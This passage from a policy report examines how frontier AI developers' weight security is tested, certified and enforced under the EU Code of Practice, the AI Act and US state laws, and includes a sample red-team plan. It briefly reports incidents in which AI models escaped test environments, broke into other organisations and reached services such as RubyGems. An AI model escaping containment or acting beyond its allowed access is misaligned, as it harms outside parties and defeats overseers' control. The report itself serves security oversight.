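The main objection is that expertise doesn't make a team independent. An excellent internal team still works for executives who want to launch the model, and it shares their assumptions. Anthropic has plenty of expertise, but Axios reported that it reviewed its test runs only after OpenAI had disclosed a failure. A company with poor expertise may also recognise the problem later than outsiders do.

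*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) studied seven US security regimes in other industries, including nuclear plants, chemicals and health care. It identified checking compliance as one of four essential elements, and found more frequent security gaps where any of the four was weak. The strictest of its proposals for AI includes inspections and independent government penetration tests.

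The Code is stricter about testing models than about testing the defences around them. Appendix 3.5 requires signatories to use independent outside evaluators unless the model is similarly safe to an older one or a proper search finds nobody qualified. It is hard to see why a developer should need outsiders to judge a model's hacking ability but not the defences that protect the model from hackers.

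The arguments for latitude justify vetting testers, limiting what they take away and letting them practise on a dummy file instead of real weights, but they don't justify having no outside test. "As appropriate" also refers to systemic risk, so a developer whose stolen model could do great harm would find it hard to argue that such tests are inappropriate.

### What a certificate covers

Developers often answer security questions with a certificate. The two most common are ISO 27001 and SOC 2, which is strictly an auditor's report.

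| | What the assessor examines | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 27001 | Whether the company has a system for identifying and managing security risks | Whether the chosen controls would stop a capable attacker |
| SOC 2, Type 1 | The design of controls on one date | Whether they kept working |
| SOC 2, Type 2 | Samples showing whether controls worked over several months | Attacks the controls weren't designed for |
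| Red-teaming | Whether a particular team can get through | Routes the team didn't try, and controls it didn't meet |

A SOC 2 Type 2 report is good evidence that a developer closes departing employees' accounts, which a red team might never check. But neither certificate requires anyone to try to break in, and both apply only to the systems within their stated scope. The developer in the opening example could obtain either without changing its help desk.

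Certificates also become outdated. FedRAMP (2026) requires cloud providers seeking its Class A certification to have completed an approved outside assessment within the past 12 months. Even 12 months is a long time at a company that rebuilds its clusters every few months. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, and want each conclusion to lapse automatically when its main assumptions no longer hold.

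### What 20 failed attacks prove

If a red team makes 20 attempts to break in and all of them fail, the result sounds impressive. Let *p* be the true chance that one attempt succeeds. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all 20 fail is (1 − *p*)^20. The highest rate still compatible with the result at 95% confidence is the one at which this chance is 5%:

(1 − *p*)^20 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) = 13.9%

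The test therefore can't rule out that about one attempt in seven succeeds. The last column shows what that would mean if a real attacker tried ten times.

| Attempts, all failed | Success rate still possible | Chance of at least one success in ten tries at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | Over 99% |
| 20 | 14% | 78% |
| 59 | 5% | 40% |
| 299 | 1% | 10% |

Real attempts aren't independent, because the same few people make them with the same tools, and the defenders may be on their guard after the first fake email. If the 20 attempts are really five variations on each of four ideas, the developer may learn little more from them than from four attempts. In that case the upper limit is 53%. AI agents can make 299 attempts cheaply, but copies of one model are likely to miss the same things.

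The formula also assumes that tests resemble real attacks. A red team usually tries a range of methods, while a thief can concentrate on the best one. The value of *p* may also change when a new employee joins or someone installs a new program.

The calculation is more reliable for random samples of equipment. If an assessor picks 59 laptops at random and all of them block USB storage, the developer can be 95% confident that no more than about 5% of its laptops fail to do so.

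### Playing the part of a state

A team of six working for eight weeks does just under one person-year of work. By RAND's definitions, an OC3 operation lasting four months takes more than three person-years, an OC4 operation about 100 and an OC5 operation thousands. Contractors also can't lawfully threaten an employee's family or tamper with another company's servers during delivery.

*AI Integrity* (2026), which is mainly about hidden sabotage of models, argues that ordinary red teams know how to break into networks but usually lack expertise in attacking machine learning. Machine learning specialists, in turn, may not know the methods a state would use. The paper recommends that the US government fund periodic exercises at frontier developers.

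Gekker and colleagues, from Irregular, RAND and other organisations, similarly conclude in their July 2026 paper that developers can generally buy tests that imitate OC3 attackers and some OC4 ones, but that no commercial team can fully imitate OC5 attackers. They propose detailed specifications for top-tier red-teaming, which their expert panel ranked second in cost-effectiveness among all AI security priorities.

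The specifications would let testers start with things a state could obtain, including an insider's login, building access, knowledge of the system and the network access a zero-day would give. A contractor who can't buy a secret flaw in a gateway can therefore start from behind the gateway. The exercise then tests whether the remaining defences hold, but it can't measure how hard the first step would have been.

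A specification would also set the team's size, skills, budget and permitted tactics. The developer would have to fix what the testers find, for example within two weeks for urgent flaws and four weeks for other serious ones. The testers would then try again. Gekker and colleagues suggest paying testers in ways that reward thorough searching. They also want a rule for weaknesses that the team notices but can't exploit, because a developer might otherwise ignore them.

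Irregular sells red-teaming and security audits to frontier developers, and the paper discloses that the company could profit from these recommendations. RAND had the paper checked by independent reviewers who had seen that disclosure. RAND's 2024 study makes similar recommendations but isn't independent support, because Irregular's co-founder Dan Lahav co-wrote both. Irregular also provided the environment in which Claude reached the internet by mistake, which suggests that specifications should cover the testers' own security.

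The arithmetic shows the difference in resources, so the case for better tests doesn't depend on trusting Irregular. Irregular's commercial interest matters more for the details, such as who may qualify as an "elite" tester. The paper also leaves most of the numbers to be filled in, so a developer can't yet use it to order the test it describes from a contractor.

### What the public has seen

Very few test results are public. In March 2025, OpenAI named the security company SpecterOps as its partner for continuous red-teaming, according to SpecterOps' *Introducing GhostWorks* (2026). This shows that OpenAI pays for testing, but not what the testers found. SpecterOps has since joined a partner programme through which it brings OpenAI's technology to its own customers (SpecterOps, 2026). There is no sign that this has affected its tests, but an assessor should ask about it.

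METR (2026) tested Anthropic's internal systems, which outsiders rarely get to do at any developer. It later published some findings, but the full 26-page report stayed private.

Developers mostly publish descriptions of their own controls. Anthropic's report on its ASL-3 protections lists limits on outgoing data, control of software on staff machines and two-person authorisation. In one of Anthropic's risk reports, about two of more than 100 pages cover the security of model weights. Such descriptions help an assessor decide what to test.

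Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies and place the best current practice at the lowest level. They recommend that the leading developers soon move to the second level, where auditors see more confidential material and rely less on what the company tells them. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the fourth level, and nobody can yet carry out such an audit.

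Some secrecy is reasonable, because a list of unfixed flaws would help attackers. Separately from anything it must show regulators, a developer could still publish who tested its defences, how long the tests lasted, what was off limits, how many serious flaws the testers found and how many remain unfixed.

### A one-page test plan

This plan covers the four general objectives in Appendix 4.1. It assumes a Security Goal of stopping criminal groups of ten professionals and any single insider.

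Six outside testers, including two who know machine-learning systems, work for eight weeks. The developer's own staff collect the documents and counts beforehand.

**Secrecy:** only the head of security, one lawyer and one executive know the dates. Testers carry a signed letter of permission.

**Target:** a one-terabyte file of random data, stored and protected like a real checkpoint.

Testers may not make threats, exploit employees' private troubles or copy customer data. If they find a real intruder, they stop and call the head of security.

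**Afterwards:** testers repeat every successful attack once the developer has fixed the flaw, within two weeks for urgent ones and four for the rest.

| Objective | On paper | Running everywhere | Against the attacker | Fails if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent unauthorised network access | Access policy and list of exceptions | Login method of every account, including suppliers' and programs' | Start with one ordinary employee's login and laptop, and try to reach the target | Testers read any of the file, or nobody responds within an hour |
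| Reduce social engineering | Procedures for email, login resets and reporting | Last 20 login resets; email policy of every domain | 20 approaches by phone, text, chat and email, using at least five different stories | One login reset skips a check, or one deceived employee is enough to reach the target |
| Reduce malware and misuse of devices | Removable-media policy and list of approved programs | Ports on every server that holds weights; 59 laptops chosen at random | Connect a fake keyboard, run an unapproved script, and copy the target to a drive | The script runs on a machine that holds weights, or the copy finishes before anyone steps in |
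| Reduce exploitation of flaws | Patch deadlines and the name of the person who can switch off a service at night | Scan of every machine, compared with the inventory | Attack with an exploit for a recently patched flaw, then start from inside one gateway as if using a zero-day | A critical update is older than RAND's SL3 limits (two days on staff devices, seven in production), or testers get from the gateway to the target |

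## How regulators and outsiders judge compliance

A test like that one shows a developer where its defences fail. Regulators, customers and the public seldom see the results, so they have to judge compliance mostly from what the developer writes about itself.

### What the AI Office reads

A signatory gives its fullest account of its security in the Model Report. Under Measure 7.3 of the European Commission's text, the signatory describes its Security Goal, every security measure in place and how those measures meet the goal. It also justifies any substitute measures, compares its security with outside standards, and outlines any new security measures it plans for the model's next versions and successors.

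The AI Office doesn't have to accept whatever Security Goal a signatory picks, because every goal must include the "non-state external threats" defined in the Code's glossary. These threats are roughly comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation, with major hacking infrastructure but no existing access to the company. This is almost the same as RAND's OC3, which gives the budget in dollars. A goal of stopping only lone hackers would therefore fall short of the Code. The glossary's definition of insiders includes senior managers and senior researchers.

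Measure 7.4 also requires the signatory to include any available reports from independent security reviews, as far as confidentiality allows, while the reviewers keep control over publication. "Any available" is a weak requirement, since Measure 7.4 doesn't make a signatory justify having had no outside security review, although it must justify in the report having had no outside evaluation of its model. If no review is attached, the AI Office should ask whether none took place or whether a contract prevents the signatory from sharing it.

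The AI Office gets the report by the time the model goes on the market, without redactions unless national security law requires them. A signatory acting in good faith may take up to 15 more business days if it sends an interim report at once. The interim report has to explain why the risks are acceptable, but it doesn't have to describe the security measures. The office might therefore not learn how the weights are protected until three weeks after the model goes on the market.

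After that, the signatory updates the report whenever something materially undermines its case that the risks are acceptable. Even a near miss could require an update, such as when the security team stops an intruder at the last gateway before any weights are taken. The signatory also sends an update at least every six months for each of its most capable models on the market, with exceptions such as when the model hasn't changed.

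None of this guarantees an informative report. "We enforce multi-factor authentication across the company" could describe almost any developer. An official can check a more specific statement, such as "On March 2, 11,940 of our 12,000 accounts accepted only hardware keys. Annex B lists the other 60 with their owners and end dates, and none of them can access model weights." Measure 10.1 requires signatories to keep track of their measures and key decisions and provide this information on request, so the office can ask for Annex B even if the report left it out.

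The public gets much less information than regulators do. Measure 10.2 requires signatories to publish a summary, with high-level descriptions of their security measures, only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. They may remove anything that would weaken their defences or reveal sensitive commercial information. A reader can usually learn that a developer encrypts its weights, but not how many people can decrypt them or which listed measures the developer has replaced.

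### An office without 802.1X

Suppose a signatory doesn't use 802.1X authentication on its office networks. Anyone who plugs in a laptop or joins the Wi-Fi gets only an internet connection. Every company service, from email to the training cluster, is behind a gateway that accepts only laptops with a company certificate and then checks the user and the request. Because 802.1X is on the Code's list for preventing unauthorised network access, the signatory has to justify this design in its Model Report.

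The Code accepts guest networks, which visitors join without a company certificate, provided they are separate from the work network. The signatory has in effect turned the whole office network into a guest network and moved the edge of the work network to the gateway. Strangers can still get onto the office network, but if the separation is complete, the design meets the objective and in one respect improves on 802.1X, because an intruder who copies a printer's hardware address gains no access to the work network.

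Complete separation is hard to achieve. A stranger on the same network as the staff can attack their laptops directly, so the switches and Wi-Fi must stop devices from contacting one another, and the laptops must refuse incoming connections. Door controllers and old file servers often can't work behind a gateway. Many offices have a private line to the data centre, and that line must end at the gateway too.

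The signatory could support its case with:

- a list of every internal service, showing whether it refuses a device without a certificate
- a record of everything an outside tester could reach from the office with an unregistered laptop
- the result of a login with a real employee's password and hardware key on a personal laptop, which the gateway should refuse
- the time between revoking a laptop's certificate and the gateway cutting it off

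Suppose the list has 412 services and 405 of them refuse the tester's laptop. Of the other seven, five are harmless pages such as the canteen menu, one is a print server, and one is the management page of a storage system that holds checkpoints. Despite the score of 98%, the signatory hasn't met the objective until it moves the storage page behind the gateway. Once it has done that and dealt with the print server, the substitute is good enough for the offices. The data centre needs its own justification, because servers there often accept connections from nearby servers without further checks.

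An assessor might still ask why the signatory doesn't use both. Google's zero trust system, BeyondCorp, still used 802.1X to assign devices to the right network when Google described it in 2014. The Code doesn't require both if the substitute achieves the objective, but 802.1X would probably have kept the tester away from the storage page while the page was exposed. A signatory that gives up this second layer should test the remaining one more often, ideally with an automatic scan every night.

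### What the AI Office can do

The Commission enforces these duties through the AI Office. According to WSGR Data Advisor, the office prefers to begin with what it calls technical compliance dialogues, and to use its formal powers if the dialogues don't settle its concerns. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes these powers as escalating steps.

| Article | Power | Use in a security case |
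|---|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information | Obtain inventories, test reports and lists of exceptions |
| 92 | Evaluate the model, with independent experts and access that can include source code | Find out how much harm a thief could do with it |
| 93 | Require compliance or risk reduction; restrict, withdraw or recall the model | Order a missing measure; a recall doesn't recover a stolen copy |
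| 101 | Fine the provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher | Punish inadequate protection or a refusal to cooperate |

According to Mondaq, a formal request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and warn of possible fines. If the answers are insufficient, or if the Scientific Panel of independent experts raises an alert, the office can evaluate the model. It may hold a structured dialogue with the provider before ordering measures. If the provider offers commitments on a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. This could work well for security, because a commitment to move every checkpoint behind a hardened interface by a set date is easier to enforce than a requirement for "adequate" security.

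The maximum fine is 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the fixed sum matters only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. At €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. Christoph gives a lower ceiling, 1% or €7.5 million, for ignoring a request or refusing access to a model, while Mondaq applies the full 3% to both. Article 101 lists both offences under the higher ceiling, so Mondaq is right, and a developer can't lower its maximum fine by ignoring a request.

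The biggest gap is that Articles 91 to 93 don't let officials enter a data centre or question an engineer. Orrick (2024) pointed out that the Commission has no direct power to conduct interviews or inspections over general-purpose models, except when it takes on the powers of a market surveillance authority. Mondaq describes a newer power to inspect premises and interview people, but it applies to AI *systems*, such as a chatbot from the company that made the underlying model. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell such systems. It is unclear whether an inspection of the chatbot could extend to the storage that holds the model's weights. WTOP News' *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that the Commission reserves the right to interview company staff during investigations, but doesn't distinguish between systems and models.

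The office can partly make up for this by asking for raw evidence, such as a list of accounts exported from the login service, rather than descriptions. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) also announced a secure channel through which people who work with providers can report possible violations to the office. A security engineer who knows that the two-person rule has a bypass could tell the office which record to demand.

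Regulators need staff to read all this material. The AI Office had more than 140 staff in June 2026, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, most with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. WTOP News reported 38 more in July. The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* put the total at around 125 in October. These figures are inconsistent, perhaps because the sources counted different things.

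The experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's security chapter wanted 100 people in the safety unit and expected the chapter's duties to apply to only 5 to 15 companies. With 40 staff and 15 companies, the unit would have fewer than three people per company, and they would also have to cover biological weapons, manipulation and every other systemic risk. A unit of that size could examine a few developers' defences closely or all of them superficially.

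### The first requests

The Commission first used these powers in the week of August 24, 2026. Henna Virkkunen, its executive vice-president for technology, confirmed this in an interview Euractiv published on August 26, *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported a spokesman's confirmation the same day. Mondaq dates the information requests to August 29, but the first were sent earlier. Its date may come from a LinkedIn post Virkkunen published that weekend, quoted in Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026).

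Many reports gave the number of recipients as more than 30, including The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026), which described the requests as a preliminary step before a possible formal investigation. Euractiv and Mondaq both explain that this figure refers to companies asked about copyright and training data. The Commission sent separate requests about safety and security to developers of the most advanced models, but hasn't said how many received them.

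Virkkunen told Euractiv that the security questions were above all about how developers prevent people, or AI, from stealing the model. The requests also covered outside evaluators' access and the monitoring of models after release. On October 9, she told the Scientific Panel that the security questions include whether models run in environments they can't break out of (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The same day, Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) relayed an interview in which she said the recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and several unnamed Chinese companies.

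Providers' answers are confidential. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, told The New Indian Express that the rules had already forced providers to hand over information, but he declined to give details. Outsiders can therefore tell that the office is asking about theft, but not whether it found the answers satisfactory.

### Does the Act cover a model still in testing?

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over incidents that summer in which their models broke into other organisations during tests. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews report, the AI Office sent formal requests after judging that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient. The office hasn't announced a finding against either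 company.

Lawyers dispute whether it could make one. Article 2(8) of the Act exempts research, testing and development on a model before it reaches the market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to testing. Four members of the European Parliament, including the Act's lead negotiator Brando Benifei, read the text similarly and call this a gap, The New Indian Express reports. Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar quoted in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), sees no consensus. He describes the Act as product legislation, built around the moment a product goes on sale.

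The Commission has described its position in more than one way. It told Soares that the duties apply from the start of the main pre-training run until the model is retired. An unnamed official told Euronews that the Commission won't enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. Regnier's account is close to the official's. Soares also reports that the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a report the Act required about an incident in May, when models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. If the Act required that report, it must cover at least some incidents that begin during testing.

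The argument matters more for theft than the debate about rogue agents suggests. A spy would most want to steal a checkpoint that isn't on the market yet. On Scannell's reading, Article 55 doesn't protect that checkpoint, and breaking the Code's commitment to protect it would not be punishable under Article 101, which covers breaches of the Act. The official's test doesn't help much either, because a stolen model would affect the EU market only long after the theft.

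The Commission does have a decent answer on security. Recital 115 of the Act calls for cybersecurity protection "along the entire model lifecycle", if appropriate, and mentions the leakage of models. Recitals help interpret an article but can't overrule it, so only a court can settle the question. In practice, a developer with one model on the market has to defend the network that holds it, which usually holds its unreleased models too.

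Regulators can also have trouble getting access to models. The EU asked for access to Claude Mythos for months before Anthropic agreed in June, The Next Web reported. The New Indian Express links the delay in testing it to American export control orders and quotes an EU official admitting that this could happen again. Providers now have a legal duty to give access for an evaluation, but an EU fine wouldn't make it lawful for an American company to break a US government order.

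### Enforcement in the United States

Only California's Attorney General can sue for penalties under SB 53, and the maximum is $1 million per violation. New York's Attorney General enforces the RAISE Act, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee developers. Penalties under that act are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The EU can fine a company with €20 billion in turnover up to several hundred times as much.

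A developer violates SB 53 if it departs from its published framework or makes a materially false or misleading statement about how well it follows the framework, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. For example, a developer would be in violation if it promised in its framework that two people approve every copy of the weights, but one administrator could make copies alone. The law provides for no routine inspection, so the Attorney General would probably learn of the violation from an employee, an incident or a subpoena. A vague framework carries less legal risk than a precise one, at least in California.

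California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. The allegation holds OpenAI to what a careful company would have done, a different standard from SB 53, which mostly concerns whether a company did what it said it would. If the case goes ahead, it may show outsiders more about OpenAI's defences than any framework has, because California can demand the company's internal documents and question its witnesses. But a settlement could keep most of those documents private.

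The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, has opened its own inquiry. In October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands for documents on safety incidents, according to Bot Mutiny. A legal non-profit has also sued OpenAI under California's computer crime law. OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit.

### Ratings by outsiders

In December 2026, the Financial Times placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, RAND's level for stopping crime syndicates and insiders (OC3). If accurate, the rating has legal weight, because the weakest attacker the Code allows signatories to plan for is very close to OC3. A signatory below SL3 may therefore be missing the Code's minimum security goal. It could reply that RAND's list is only a benchmark, that it has met the goal by other means, or that it is still phasing measures in.

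Ratings of this kind usually depend on people who can't be named. Such a source can be excellent evidence for a single fact, for example that 200 people can copy weights when the company has implied far fewer, but is much weaker evidence for a developer's overall security level. RAND's version of SL3 has 262 controls, spread across offices, clusters and suppliers, and hardly anyone at a large developer knows the state of all of them. A security engineer may know every weakness in the login system but nothing about the data centre, and a former employee's knowledge of the network may be out of date. Sources also have motives, such as a grievance or a budget to defend.

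"Just below SL3" is also hard to interpret because it doesn't show which controls are missing. If a developer has 250 of the 262 controls, the missing twelve might all be minor, or they might include one that would stop a single engineer from stealing the model. A useful rating would include the missing controls, the date, and whether anyone had tried to get past the other controls. The AI Office can get much of this with an Article 91 request, so leaks may be most useful for helping officials decide what to ask for.

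Outsiders can also judge companies by their public documents. In December 2025, Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the French non-profit SaferAI published *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve frameworks would have scored 52%.

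Anyone can repeat the scoring from the same texts, which is an advantage over relying on anonymous sources. But the scores measure what companies have written about risk management as a whole, and security is only one part of that. A developer can score badly because its document is thin, even if its defences are excellent, or score well on a detailed document that nobody follows. Low scores do show that companies haven't publicly committed to much, which matters in California because the Attorney General can hold a developer only to the framework it has published.

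### How much to publish

Developers have good reasons to keep some information secret, such as unfixed flaws and the names of the thirty people who can decrypt the weights. Publishing the names would help anyone planning to bribe one of those people.

Cryptographers have long followed Kerckhoffs's principle, that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. The principle applies well to the design of defences, since a thief who reads that every copy of a model needs two people's approval still has to fool two people. It applies badly to unfixed flaws and details about staff. A developer can therefore sensibly publish most of how its defences are meant to work, but not where they currently fail.

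Developers may keep security details secret to protect their models or to avoid embarrassment, and outsiders can't tell which. Somebody trustworthy has to read the full text and judge. In the EU that is the AI Office, which then holds descriptions of how every signatory to the Code guards its weights. The spies those safeguards are meant to stop will want to read these too. The Code lets the office specify a secure channel for Model Reports, but it might be safer for officials to read the most sensitive annexes at the developer's premises and take no copy away.

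An agreed audit protocol would reduce how much information has to be shared. It would specify in advance which sites the auditor visits, who chooses the samples, what counts as a failure, when the result expires and what the public learns. NIST already publishes assessment procedures for the catalogue behind RAND's SL3 controls, so auditors wouldn't have to invent a way of checking each one. Illinois will need a similar protocol for its compulsory audits. Customers could learn a good deal from a short public result that would be of almost no use to a thief, such as: "On March 3, 2027, an independent auditor found 260 of 262 SL3 controls working at every site that holds weights. The developer has until May 1 to fix the other two."

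### Voluntary or compulsory standards

The strongest argument for voluntary standards is that they can be updated quickly. AI agents with their own logins were rare when the Commission published the Code in July 2025, and a detailed law written that month would have given developers little guidance on them. Companies also know their own clusters far better than any official, and a compulsory checklist can lead good engineers to work on what the inspector will check instead of the real weakness.

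A voluntary standard relies on the developer's own interest in security, but much of the harm from a stolen model would fall on other people. A company that delays a launch by three months to protect its weights bears the whole loss and gets only part of the benefit. It also can't easily prove to customers that it did so, which weakens the commercial reward for being careful.

Mitch and colleagues at RAND compared seven American security regimes in other industries. Their comparison suggests that good rules aren't enough if nobody checks compliance, but the industries are too few and too different to show how much checking alone would achieve.

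The United States checks security much more strictly at nuclear plants than at chemical plants. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stages mock armed attacks on nuclear power plants at least once every three years, and operators must correct any weaknesses the attacks expose. Chemical plants had a compulsory antiterrorism programme with federal inspections until July 2023, when Congress let it lapse. The plants could keep their fences and cameras, but the government lost its authority to check them. Compulsory rules last only as long as they have political support, which applies to the EU as well, given Washington's hostility to its digital rules.

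A binding contract and a detailed standard weren't enough to make Defense Department contractors comply consistently with cybersecurity rules without someone to check. For years, contractors that held sensitive military information largely vouched for their own compliance with NIST's rules. In 2019 the department's inspector general found that contractors weren't consistently applying those rules, and in November 2025 the department began phasing in a system under which outside assessors certify many contractors.

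The closest parallel to the Code's substitution rule is in American health care. Under the US security rule for medical records, some measures, including encryption, are "addressable", meaning that a hospital may use a reasonable alternative if it documents why. In January 2025 the Department of Health and Human Services proposed to abolish the category, with limited exceptions, partly because some organisations had been treating "addressable" as "optional". The Code guards against this by requiring signatories to justify each substitute to the AI Office. This safeguard works only if an official reads the justification for a missing measure, asks for the list of 412 services, and notices the storage page.
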